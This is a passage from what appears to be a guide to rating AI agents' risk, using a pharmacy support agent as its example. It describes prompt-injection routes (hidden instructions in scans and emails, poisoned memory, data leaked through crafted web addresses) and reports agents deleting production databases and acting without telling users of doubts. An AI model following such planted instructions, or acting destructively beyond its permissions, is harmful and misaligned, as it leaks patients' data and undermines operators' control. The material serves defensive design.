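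Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in what an agent reads, like the refund request in the scanned prescription. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points out that an attacker who can write to an agent's memory can plant instructions that survive into later sessions. It advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

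Filters and special training reduce the risk, but tests of these defences can be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study discussed by Willison (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human attackers in a 500-person competition defeated all 12. Newer defences may do better, but before relying on one, the pharmacy should ask its supplier for results against attackers who kept trying.

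The class of data alone cannot determine the controls. An agent that reads prescriptions entered by the pharmacy's own staff and cannot send anything out is much safer than one that reads the same prescriptions but also reads emails from strangers and can reply to them.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the idea from theft to other kinds of damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

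- **A:** it "can process untrustworthy inputs", such as emails from strangers.
- **B:** it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data", such as an inbox or a production server.
- **C:** it "can change state or communicate externally", for instance by editing a record or sending a message.

Meta explains the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that manages a user's inbox. An attacker sends a spam email with a hidden instruction, and the bot reads it (A). The instruction tells the bot to collect the inbox's private contents (B) and forward them to the attacker (C). Each step depends on a different property, so removing any one of the three stops the attack, even if the model always follows hidden instructions. This is the rule's main attraction, because the published defences performed so poorly.

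If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot split it by starting a new session with an empty context window, Meta holds that the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developers must use "another reliable means of validation". This supervision substitutes for removing one of the properties, because at least one step no longer depends on a model that may be following the attacker's instructions.

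Meta gives an example of each pair, and each still leaves some room for harm.

A travel assistant has A because it searches the web, and B because it has access to the user's private details. A person must confirm every booking or payment, and the assistant cannot visit web addresses that it has composed itself. A malicious website could still lead it to recommend a bad hotel. Confirmation also depends on the user's attention, and Meta acknowledges that people may approve a warning without reading it.

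A research assistant has A and C. It browses freely and fills in forms, but its browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins, and it gets little private information beyond the user's request. Willison objected that this pair can cause harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also relabeled the pairs in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because developers must now decide which systems are sensitive. An agent with no access to its user's sensitive data or systems could still post libel on a public forum.

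A coding agent has B and C. It changes production systems, but a filter lets in only data from authors the company trusts, and people review data that the filter wrongly blocked. Limiting the agent to this pair stops an outside attacker's instructions but not the agent's own mistakes. Nobody is reported to have attacked the coding agents that deleted the databases at Replit's customer and at PocketOS, so the rule could have permitted both agents. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks that the rule does not address.

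An agent can also change pairs during a session. It might browse the web with A and C, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent, because a hidden instruction from the web may still be in the context window. Even a new session offers no protection if the agent starts it by reading notes that an attacker influenced in the last one. Developers should either clear the memory between sessions or treat it as an untrustworthy input.

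The pharmacy's agent has all three properties. It reads scans and messages from customers (A), has access to health information (B), and can issue refunds and cancel orders (C). Removing A would mean ignoring what customers write, which defeats the purpose of customer support. Removing B would leave the agent unable to answer questions about orders. The realistic choice is to restrict C by having a person approve refunds, cancellations and messages, at least at first. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, so the agent would still need tightly limited permissions.

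### Rating actions along with data

For the same reason, Stanford's *Know Your Risks* keeps the university's data classes but adds an AI system's actions, influence on decisions, autonomy and external exposure as factors. The university requires staff to classify every AI system before deployment and to update the level as the system's capabilities change.

| Level | Typical system | Main requirements |
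|---|---|---|
| Low | Searches or summarises Low Risk data for internal use | A self-deployment checklist |
| Moderate | Analyses internal data, informs internal decisions or uses tools within set workflows | The above, plus monitoring, accuracy tests and a way to reach a person |
| High | Handles sensitive data or makes tool calls affecting it, runs across major record systems without oversight, or takes actions that are hard to reverse | The above, plus human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested kill switch |

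The extra factors can give a system a higher risk level than its data. Stanford classes student applications as only Moderate Risk data, but an AI system that screens applicants is high-risk because it influences decisions about people's lives. However, the levels overlap, so a system that analyses health information to inform internal decisions fits the descriptions of both moderate and high risk. The natural solution would be to choose the higher level, as Stanford does for mixed data.

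Stanford separately sorts agents by where they act and whom they reach. An individual agent helps one person, and its main risk is that sensitive data will leave the university through prompts and attachments. An internal workflow agent often has elevated privileges, so the main concern is that it can take powerful actions at scale. An external-facing agent deals with outsiders and needs AI disclosure, output filters, continuous monitoring and a named person on call for incidents. The pharmacy's agent would be high-risk and external-facing, and its untested off switch would fail Stanford's requirements as well.

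Huang (2025) proposes a two-dimensional matrix in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The matrix responds to an AWS scheme that describes read-only agents as having "No Agency". Huang considers this misleading because such an agent still chooses what to search for, which sources to use and how to combine the results. An agent could assemble a sensitive picture of someone from records that reveal little on their own.

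The matrix gives a risk score by multiplying a score for what the agent can do with data by a score for its agency. The data score is 1 for reading, 2 for writing and 3 for both. Agency here means freedom from human approval and is scored from 1 to 3. Huang's example of a bank's fraud-detection agent reads transactions continuously without approval but cannot block them, so it scores $1 \times 3 = 3$. The pharmacy's agent reads and writes, and would score $3 \times 2 = 6$ if it needed approval only for high-risk operations. At that score, Huang calls for advanced security capabilities and approval from the organisation's leaders.

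Separating the two dimensions is useful, but the score leaves out the sensitivity of the data, which Huang lists only among other factors to consider. An unsupervised agent that reads every prescription in the country scores 3, the same as one that reads cinema listings. No read-only agent can score higher, which seems too low for one that can pass on what it reads.

### Why a disclosure can be as final as a deletion

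An agent that can read sensitive data and send it out can do damage as irreversible as deleting the data, and sometimes worse. If the pharmacy's agent deletes a thousand orders, staff can restore them from a backup, but if it emails them to a stranger, the pharmacy can't undo the disclosure or check whether the stranger made copies.

Some disclosures are more permanent than others. Staff can replace a leaked password within minutes, and a bank can cancel a leaked card number, but nobody can replace a leaked diagnosis. How far the data spreads also depends on who receives it. A prescription sent to the wrong pharmacist in the same company may not spread beyond that pharmacist.

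For restricted data, the important controls are those that work before any data leaves, because a tested rollback cannot undo a disclosure. The table of deployment categories requires human approval for every change in a beta, but a disclosure may change nothing in the pharmacy's records. When the data is restricted, the beta should also require approval for everything the agent sends out.

An agent can send data out while seeming only to read a web page. A hidden instruction could tell it to open a web address that ends with a patient's name and medicine, and whoever runs the website would receive those details as part of the request. This is why Meta would stop its travel assistant from visiting addresses the assistant has written itself.

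Approving every message by hand would be slow for a busy pharmacy. The pharmacy could instead use a messaging tool that sends only to the address on the customer's order, whatever the model requests. This stops the agent from writing to strangers, but a malicious customer could still upload a scan with a hidden instruction to include the last ten orders in the reply. To prevent that leak, the pharmacy also has to limit what the agent can read.

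### Lowering the class before launch

Since the controls depend partly on the data, a team can sometimes reduce them by giving the agent less sensitive data.

Masking replaces identifying details with codes before the model sees them. The pharmacy's agent could write a message to "customer 4821", and ordinary software could add the name and address afterwards. Stanford refers its staff to the list of 18 HIPAA identifiers, which is a useful checklist of what to mask. But masking easily misses details in free text, such as "leave it with my sister at the bakery". A rare medicine and a small town may together identify an unnamed patient. Even with the medicine removed, a refund record that names the customer could still be protected health information, because Stanford's definition includes payments for health care. The file that links codes to customers also remains restricted.

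Synthetic data replaces real patients with invented ones, so a leak is harmless if the records don't copy real ones. For teams starting out, Stanford recommends a pilot with Low Risk data, limited scope and human approvals. However, invented orders leave out many of the hard cases, and they lower the data's risk class only for the trial. The class rises again as soon as someone connects the live records, so the stricter controls have to be ready by then.

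Narrow queries suit a live agent better. Stanford tells its staff to access only the minimum information they need, and a tool can enforce the same rule for an agent. The pharmacy's tool could take the customer's identity from the login and return only that customer's open order instead of searching the whole database. The malicious customer's hidden instruction then couldn't make the agent reveal other customers' orders. The prescription would still be restricted data, but a single conversation would expose only one patient's data.

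The limits have to match the task. For a read-only agent with moderate freedom, Huang suggests an alert when one session reads more than 10,000 records. At the pharmacy, where a normal conversation needs only one or two prescriptions, that limit would allow thousands to leak without an alert. Even a strict limit for each session can fail if an attacker opens hundreds of sessions, so the pharmacy should also count records across sessions. Even a tool that discloses only whether an order needs refrigeration can reveal sensitive information, because the answer may suggest that the customer uses insulin.

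Masked data should stay in its original class until someone has checked it. The pharmacy could give a sample to a person outside the development team and ask them to identify the patients. If they can name even one, the data is still restricted.

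## How reversibility changes the controls

Limiting the data an agent can read does not limit the damage its changes can cause. The pharmacy's agent needs access to only one patient's record to cancel that patient's insulin, and reinstating the order may not undo the harm if nobody notices the mistake soon enough.

How reversible an action is depends on four questions:

- Can anyone restore the earlier state?
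- What would that cost?
- How long does the chance to do it last?
- Will anyone notice the error before that time runs out?

An undo button makes restoration possible but doesn't ensure that it happens in time. A cancelled insulin order is easy to reinstate, but that comes too late if nobody notices the cancellation until the patient has missed doses.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

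An action is reversible if someone can fully and easily restore the earlier state. It is compensable if a later action, such as refunding a wrong charge, can offset its effect without restoring that state. It is irreversible if neither is possible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agents that must change course mid-task, also counts an action as irreversible when compensating for it would cost too much. This is sensible because a pharmacy that mailed the wrong leaflet to 50,000 customers could in theory collect every copy, but doing so would be too expensive.

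At the pharmacy, changing a delivery note before anyone packs the order is reversible. Charging a customer twice is compensable, because a refund returns the money but leaves two extra lines on the statement and perhaps an overdraft fee. Telling a stranger about a patient's diagnosis is irreversible. So is sending an alert to a director's phone at 11pm, an example from an engineer's blog post, *When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* (tianpan.co, 2026).

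Reversing an action in the database does not always reverse its effects elsewhere. Suppose an agent mistakenly cancels a patient's order for the last box of insulin, and the stock system immediately reassigns the box to another patient, who receives a confirmation. Reinstating the cancelled order takes one click, but the pharmacy would then have promised the same box to two people.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The cancelled insulin order fails the last condition as soon as the other patient gets the confirmation.

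Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, each with a default policy:

| Class | Meaning | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover, for instance because repair needs a person or an outside process | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act autonomously |

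R3 is a useful extra class for actions that someone could probably repair, but where nobody knows what the repair would take. An organisation with only three classes should treat these actions as irreversible until somebody has tried the repair.

A tool's name is not enough to determine its class. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text in a rich-text editor. "Close tab" was therefore harmless or destructive depending on the browser and the web page.

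### When a review before the action pays

A company can pay someone to check each action before the agent takes it. Whether this is worth the money depends on six quantities:

- $p$: the share of the agent's proposed actions that are wrong
- $L$: the loss if an error stands
- $R$: the cost of repairing an error that someone notices in time
- $d$: the chance that someone does notice in time
- $q$: the share of errors that a reviewer catches
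- $c$: the cost of one review

A wrong action costs $R$ with probability $d$ and $L$ with probability $1-d$. Without a review, the expected loss per action is therefore

$$p[dR + (1-d)L].$$

A reviewer who catches a share $q$ of the errors removes that share of the loss, so the review pays when

$$q\,p[dR + (1-d)L] > c.$$

If nobody can undo the action, noticing the error afterward doesn't reduce the loss. The expected loss is then $pL$, and the review is worthwhile when $qpL > c$.

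Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of actions are wrong, an uncorrected error costs $2,000, and repairing one costs $20. A review costs $3 and catches 80% of errors.

| Action | Expected loss without a review | Saved by a review | Does the review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo available, 90% of errors noticed in time | $1.09 | $0.87 | No |
| Undo available, 50% noticed in time | $5.05 | $4.04 | Yes |
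| Undo available, 10% noticed in time | $9.01 | $7.21 | Yes |
| No undo | $10.00 | $8.00 | Yes |

The irreversible action needs a review even when people notice most errors in time. The reversible action needs one only when they notice fewer than about 63%. If they notice only 10%, the ability to undo the action is barely worth having.

Better detection can be cheaper than a reviewer. Suppose the pharmacy automatically texts every patient whose order the agent has cancelled, and this raises the share of errors noticed in time from 50% to 90%. The texts save $3.96 per cancellation and cost a few cents, while a reviewer would save $4.04 and cost $3.

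The pharmacy shouldn't count on the agent to notice its own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures don't estimate $d$, because the sample excludes every run in which an agent caught its mistake and succeeded. Another limitation is that an AI model did the annotation.

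Irreversibility alone does not justify a review. With the error and catch rates above, a $3 review is worth paying for only if an irreversible mistake would cost more than $750. Reviewing a $200 refund would save just 80 cents on average. But this calculation applies only to honest mistakes. An attacker who finds a hidden instruction that works can put it in every request, and nearly all of those refunds will be wrong. The pharmacy should also require a review for insulin regardless of the formula, because an error could kill someone.

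The formula also assumes that reviewers catch obscure errors as often as obvious ones. Suppose people would notice 60% of errors in time without a review. By the formula, a review then saves $3.25 and just pays for itself. But if the reviewer catches all of those errors and only half of the rest, the review saves only $2.06, even though the catch rate is still 80%.

Making an action reversible can change an agent's error rate. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents tasks such as cancelling a named person's flight reservation. The search displayed one reservation but reported that two matched, so a careful agent would look at the other one or ask the user. For 13 older models, the researchers then made the action reversible, said so in the tool's description and supplied a restore tool. Agents that had previously held back acted more often.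 Of the 12 models that acted in this situation, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

In the illustrative example, if an undo doubled the error rate to 1% and the share noticed in time fell from 90% to 80%, a review would save $3.33 and become worth its cost. Newer models may have less of this problem. The latest Claude and GPT models that Zhao and colleagues tested always looked up the second record and then never acted, although the researchers did not test them with an undo. A team that adds an undo should measure the agent's error rate again.

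### The economics of keeping options open

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, made a more general case for caution about irreversible choices. They argued that keeping an option open has value when the decision maker will know more later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument as a choice over two periods, which is easy to follow with invented numbers.

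A landowner can flood a valley for a reservoir now or decide next year. Flooding is permanent. The reservoir would earn $10 million this year and $60 million afterwards. The untouched valley earns nothing this year and is worth either $100 million or nothing afterwards, with equal probability. The landowner will learn which from a survey before next year's decision.

Waiting for the survey is worth $80 million on average, because half the time the owner keeps a valley worth $100 million and half the time she builds a reservoir worth $60 million. Flooding the valley now is worth $70 million. An owner who looks only at averages would still flood it now, because the valley will be worth $50 million on average, less than the reservoir, and so waiting seems to offer at most $60 million.

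In general, if $X$ and $Y$ are the later values of the two options, the chance to learn before choosing adds

$$E[\max(X,Y)] - \max(E[X],E[Y]) \ge 0.$$

In the example this value, which economists call the quasi-option value, is $20 million. It does not depend on disliking risk, so even an owner who is happy to gamble should wait. Fisher treated it as equivalent to the option value in investment theory, the gain to an investor from being able to postpone. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning once the valley is preserved from the net value of preserving it. The net value here is $10 million, because an owner who waits gives up this year's earnings from the reservoir.

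The argument implies that an agent should prefer whichever of two similar actions is easier to undo. If the pharmacy's agent can archive an old account for a few cents, it should do that rather than erase the account, because someone may need it later. However, the analogy with the valley soon weakens.

The OECD points out that quasi-option value requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. The landowner's survey arrives whether or not she does anything, but if an agent holds a refund for ten minutes and nobody looks at it, the pharmacy learns nothing. A delay is useful only if it comes with a check, which the company has to pay for.

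Operators often learn how reliable an agent is by letting it act. A pharmacy that makes its agent wait indefinitely will never find out how often the agent is wrong. The pharmacy can learn from mistakes in reversible actions, such as drafting, with little harm, though an agent that writes good drafts may still be bad at deciding which orders to cancel. Waiting can also be irreversible, because if the agent holds an insulin order until after the courier's last collection, the patient goes without insulin.

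### Stopping short of the effect

An organisation can often make an action more reversible by changing the software around the agent. Dry runs, drafts and delayed execution leave time to stop an action before it takes effect.

In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. A preview such as "This will cancel 212 orders" can show a reviewer a mistake that isn't visible in the instruction "cancel expired orders". The preview can be wrong if the data changes before the real run. The agent may also write a new request for the real run that differs from the one somebody checked, so the software should execute exactly the request it previewed. Even a preview can have effects. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database query beginning with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, can call functions that change it.

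A draft leaves the final step to someone else, but this works only if the agent has no other tool that can take that step. The draft also has to stay private, because a colleague who sees a draft invitation in a shared calendar may rearrange her afternoon before anyone sends it.

Delayed execution puts an action in a queue and carries it out after a set time unless somebody objects. An hour's delay gives little protection at three in the morning if nobody is awake to object. The off switch also has to empty the queue, or any cancellations still queued will go through after staff have turned the agent off. The pharmacy should check this when it tests the switch.

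### Saving the earlier state

Soft deletion hides a record and erases it only later, perhaps after 30 days. It doesn't help if no one notices a mistaken deletion before then, or if the agent can also permanently erase hidden records. It may be unsuitable for data that the law requires the company to erase promptly.

A snapshot, which is a copy of a system's state at one moment, offers no protection if the agent can delete it. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database with a token that could also delete the backups. Backups therefore need to be stored in an account that none of the agent's credentials can access.

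Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a text file, and then another writer changed a different paragraph. Restoring the snapshot erased the other writer's change in all four versions of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the other writer's change in all four. When both edits affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve.

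The same thing happened with other tools. When someone had added a row to a table that the agent created, deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compares the restored system with the original would miss the lost work. In Git, a system for tracking versions of code, the standard undo removed the latest commit, which was a colleague's, and left the agent's in place. At the pharmacy, restoring last night's snapshot to recover one cancelled order would erase a day of new orders.

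These were small tests on local files and databases, chosen to check specific claims about recovery, so they do not show how often restoration fails in practice.

### Undoing what has left the system

Developers can also take snapshots of the agent itself and return it to an earlier point. But correcting what an agent knows does not undo its changes to the environment, as *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and environment together. This helps inside a sandbox, but restoring a snapshot cannot reverse a payment that a bank has already made.

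Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can even make matters worse, because the agent no longer remembers what it did after that point. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a checkpoint from before it had completed an outside action. The agent repeated the action in all 10 trials, but never in the 10 runs without a restore. The experiment used one model and simulated services, but they also found reports of repeated actions or related problems for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

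The remedy Zheng and colleagues propose is an effect log, a record outside the agent's memory of what it has already done to other systems. After a restore, software compares each new request with the log and, if the action has already happened, returns the old result instead of repeating it. They have not built or tested this, and the language model that would compare the requests could misjudge them. A crash between the action and the log entry would leave the action unrecorded, so the software should record each planned action before taking it.

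Even with a perfect log, rolling back often doesn't solve the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of its 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

Unique keys on requests prevent duplicates only if the receiving system checks them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by running each task twice, once undisturbed and once with the confirmation lost after the change had gone through. Agents using two small open models completed 84% of the undisturbed runs. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete.

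Adding keys to the agent's requests raised recovery only from 43% to 53%, and with 12 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Only three of the 12 receiving services recognised the keys. With two commercial models, recovery rose from 33% to 97% once every service recognised them, and the duplicates disappeared. The pharmacy should therefore ask its payment provider whether it rejects repeated requests, and test the answer. Keys can still fail if the agent generates a new key when it retries.

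When a fault interrupted a change halfway, neither simple retries nor idempotency keys recovered any run on the four tasks that Sah and colleagues could test this way. Checking the system's state before retrying recovered one of the four tasks. In another, the check could not detect the half-finished upload, so the agent sent the file again. All the services were simulated, and each run had only one fault.

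When nobcan restore the earlier state, the remaining option is a compensating action. Software engineers use a pattern called a saga, in which each step has a predefined step to offset it if a later one fails. The compensating step can also fail, for example when a refund goes to a card the customer has closed. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, conclude that the organisation may have to control an effect before it happens if nobody can compensate for or reverse it.

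*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a strict version of this idea. Before an agent changes anything, its software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. The software scores each step from 0 to 1 by how fully it reverses the effect, and the sequence gets the lowest of these scores, $\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$. The software blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.8.

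Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but five did worse on shop tasks, and the two strongest models mostly did worse. The scores measure how well agents completed their tasks, not how much harm the software prevented, so some of the lost performance may have been worth it. But many legitimate tasks end in an irreversible action, so sending those actions to a person would probably be better than blocking them all.

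### How common irreversible actions are

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls appear irreversible, based on classifications by its own model, Claude, that the company checked against internal data where it could. However, Claude classified each call in isolation, and its classifications could not distinguish real use from tests or account for any later review in a customer's own systems.

The share of calls that are irreversible may also be a misleading guide to the share of tasks with irreversible results. If an agent reads 124 files and then sends one email to a customer in each task, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every task it completes includes an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work that takes many calls, such as repeated edits to files.

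Reviewing irreversible actions is affordable when they make up a small share of calls. At $3 per review, checking only the 8 irreversible actions in every 1,000 calls would cost $24, compared with $3,000 for reviewing every call.

The tools available to agents look more dangerous than the calls agents make. Waghmare and Sufi classified 62% of 536 tools as "no effect" and 21% as irreversible. Among the tools that change something, 57% were irreversible. They counted every tool that deliberately sends content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can later delete the message.

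These labels are drafts, written with help from AI. One of the two authors reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could repair it. An organisation should therefore rate its own tools in its own setting instead of copying a public list.

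Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether a gate based on these classes would stop attacks. They replayed recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simple gate that required approval before anything it classed as a write would have paused 18 of the attacks. A gate that used the reversibility classes and tracked what the agent had read would have paused all 29. The other 11 involved web visits, which this stricter gate treated as a possible way to send data out. Both gates would have required approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, with the stricter gate requiring it only nine more times across 1,209 runs. The replay cannot show whether people would have made the right decision when asked.

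### What this changes at the launch

The table of deployment categories makes both tested rollback and human approval launch-blocking in production. Reversibility determines which of the two provides most of the protection. The agent can usually take an action without approval if staff have shown that they can undo it in time. When nobody can undo an action, there is no rollback to test, so the protection has to come before the action. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice for agents that operate X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. It recommends software that can require an operator's approval for any call that changes an instrument's state or that nobody can undo.

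The pharmacy could apply this to each of its agent's actions as follows.

| Action | Class | Control before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a message | Reversible | The agent has no tool for sending it |
| Send a message | Irreversible | A person approves it |
| Issue a refund | Compensable | The payment provider rejects duplicates, and a daily limit caps the total |
| Cancel an ordinary order | Reversible for one hour | The system keeps the stock reserved for that hour and texts the patient at once |
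| Cancel an order for insulin or another critical medicine | Treated as irreversible | A pharmacist approves it |

The daily limit matters because a $200 limit on each refund does not stop an attacker from requesting a hundred refunds. The hour's delay makes a cancellation reversible only if the text arrives and the medicine is still on the shelf when the order is reinstated. Before the launch, someone should check both by having the agent cancel a test order late in the evening, then reinstating it after 50 minutes.

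## Assigning a risk tier from several factors

The pharmacy has now rated its agent's data and each of the agent's actions. To choose a list of controls, it needs to combine these ratings into a single risk tier, which also depends on how freely the agent acts and who can send it messages.

### What the tier describes

A tier describes a deployment, which means a model together with its tools, data and permissions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, identifies a deployment by its model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, operating environment, owner and date. The same product poses a different risk in a sandbox with read-only credentials than with production credentials, so adding a single credential can change the tier.

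OpenAI offers three measures for comparing deployments:

- **Reachable surface:** everything the agent can read or do, and everywhere it can send things.
- **Effective blast radius:** the harm that is still possible with the security controls in force.
- **Maximum completed effect:** as explained earlier, the worst outcome it can bring about before another independent decision.

The pharmacy agent's reachable surface includes prescriptions, refunds, cancellations and everyone it can write to. Suppose a person approves each message, a pharmacist approves cancellations of critical medicines, and refunds are capped at $2,000 a day. The maximum completed effect is then probably $2,000 of false refunds, or the cancellation of an ordinary order that nobody reinstates in time. The blast radius is arguably larger, since a hurried pharmacist could still approve an insulin cancellation by mistake.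 OpenAI discusses a similar agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval for each reply limits what the agent can send, but doesn't undo its reading of a sensitive record or stop a leak by another permitted route.

If the tier determines which controls an agent needs, the team shouldn't count those controls when it sets the tier. Otherwise the team could rate the agent low because a pharmacist approves cancellations, then remove the pharmacist because low-tier agents don't need one. The reachable surface is the better basis for the tier, and the maximum completed effect is useful afterwards for checking that the controls are sufficient. Hard limits, such as the $200 cap on each refund, can count towards the tier as long as anyone who raises the cap has to rate the agent again.

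### Singapore's list of factors

Version 1.5 of the Singapore framework, which IMDA published in May 2026, separates factors that affect the impact of a failure from those that affect its likelihood. The last column applies these factors to the pharmacy.

| Affects | Factor | The pharmacy's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | The work's tolerance of error | Low, since some orders are for insulin |
| Impact | Access to sensitive data, especially with lasting memory | Reads prescriptions |
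| Impact | Access to external systems | Can pass data to a payment provider |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Changes orders, but with only a few tools |
| Impact | Reversibility | Cannot undo a disclosure or some cancellations |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Chooses its own steps |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Mostly short tasks, with some tangled complaints |
| Likelihood | Exposure to external systems | Reads messages and scans from strangers |
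| Likelihood | Reliance on an outside supplier | Runs on a model the pharmacy can't inspect |
| Likelihood | System complexity | Works alone, without other agents |

External access is in both halves of the list because an agent can leak data to outside systems and pick up hidden instructions from them. A team that adds up all ten factors will count external access twice, which may be right, but the team should decide deliberately whether to do so.

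IMDA describes the list as non-exhaustive and gives no formula for combining the factors. It does recommend threat modelling, in which a team works through the specific ways an attacker could compromise the system. This helps correct the likelihood ratings, because an attacker can keep trying until a rare failure happens.

### Three agents, four methods

Consider three invented agents at the pharmacy. A news agent chooses articles from the web and writes a daily digest for staff. A fridge agent adjusts the temperature of the vaccine store, using only sensor readings and following a fixed procedure. The third is the customer-support agent. A rater might score them from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on five of the factors:

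| Factor | News | Fridge | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Irreversibility | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Scope of actions | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Outside exposure | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **9** | **8** | **13** |

Four common methods give quite different results. The cut-offs for the sum are invented (up to 9 is low, 10 to 12 is medium, and 13 or more is high), and so are the impact and likelihood scores, which run from 1 to 5.

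| Method | News | Fridge | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of points | Low | Low | High |
| Impact × likelihood, threshold 9 | 2 × 4 = 8, below | 5 × 1 = 5, below | 4 × 4 = 16, above |
| Highest factor wins | High | High | High |
| Two-way matrix | Low | Medium | High |

### Where a sum fails

One wrong setting over a weekend could ruin the vaccines in the fridge, and if nobody noticed, patients would receive doses that no longer worked. Yet adding the scores makes the fridge agent look like the safest of the three, because its low scores on the other factors offset its high score for irreversibility. Doubling the weight of irreversibility barely helps, because the fridge agent then scores 11 and the news agent 10.

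*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Its illustrative decision-support agent averages only 1.42, below the 1.5 associated with medium risk, although it scores 3 for data sensitivity because such agents may use clinical or financial records. The framework therefore overrides the average and puts any agent that scores 3 on at least one dimension in the top tier.

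### Multiplying impact by likelihood

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, multiplies each risk's impact and likelihood scores in its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. GovTech's *For AI Developers* gives the example of an agent that checks facts using the web and an internal database. The agent's developers listed 35 risks, scored each one, and kept the six that scored above 3 × 3, including hidden instructions on websites (4 × 5) and unreliable sources (5 × 4). They then chose controls for those six and considered what risk would remain.

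This is a good way to decide which risks need attention, but it rates individual risks, not whole agents. The comparison above uses each agent's highest-scoring risk, and the fridge agent still falls below the threshold because a catastrophe that seems very unlikely scores only 5. Nobody can reliably tell a likelihood of 1 from a 2 for an agent that has never run, yet a 2 would raise the score to 10 and the risk would need controls.

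*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a research paper on the same framework, sets separate minimums for impact and likelihood. In one example the minimums are 3 and 4, so a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would meet the website's threshold but fall short of the paper's minimum for likelihood. Organisations choose the minimums according to their appetite for risk, so the same agent can need many more controls at a cautious company.

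The impact scores can also rest on a fragile assumption. In one of the paper's examples, an agent builds web apps, and the risk that it deletes a database gets an impact score of only 3 because the app runs in a staging environment. The PocketOS agent was also working in a staging environment when it deleted the production database.

### When the highest factor wins

Under the third method, an agent's tier is the highest rating it gets on any factor. FIPS 199 uses this rule for types of information, and Stanford places an AI system in its high tier if the system meets any one of several descriptions. The rule rightly puts the fridge agent in the top tier, but it also puts the news agent there because it reads the open web, even though the worst that agent can do is mislead staff about the news.

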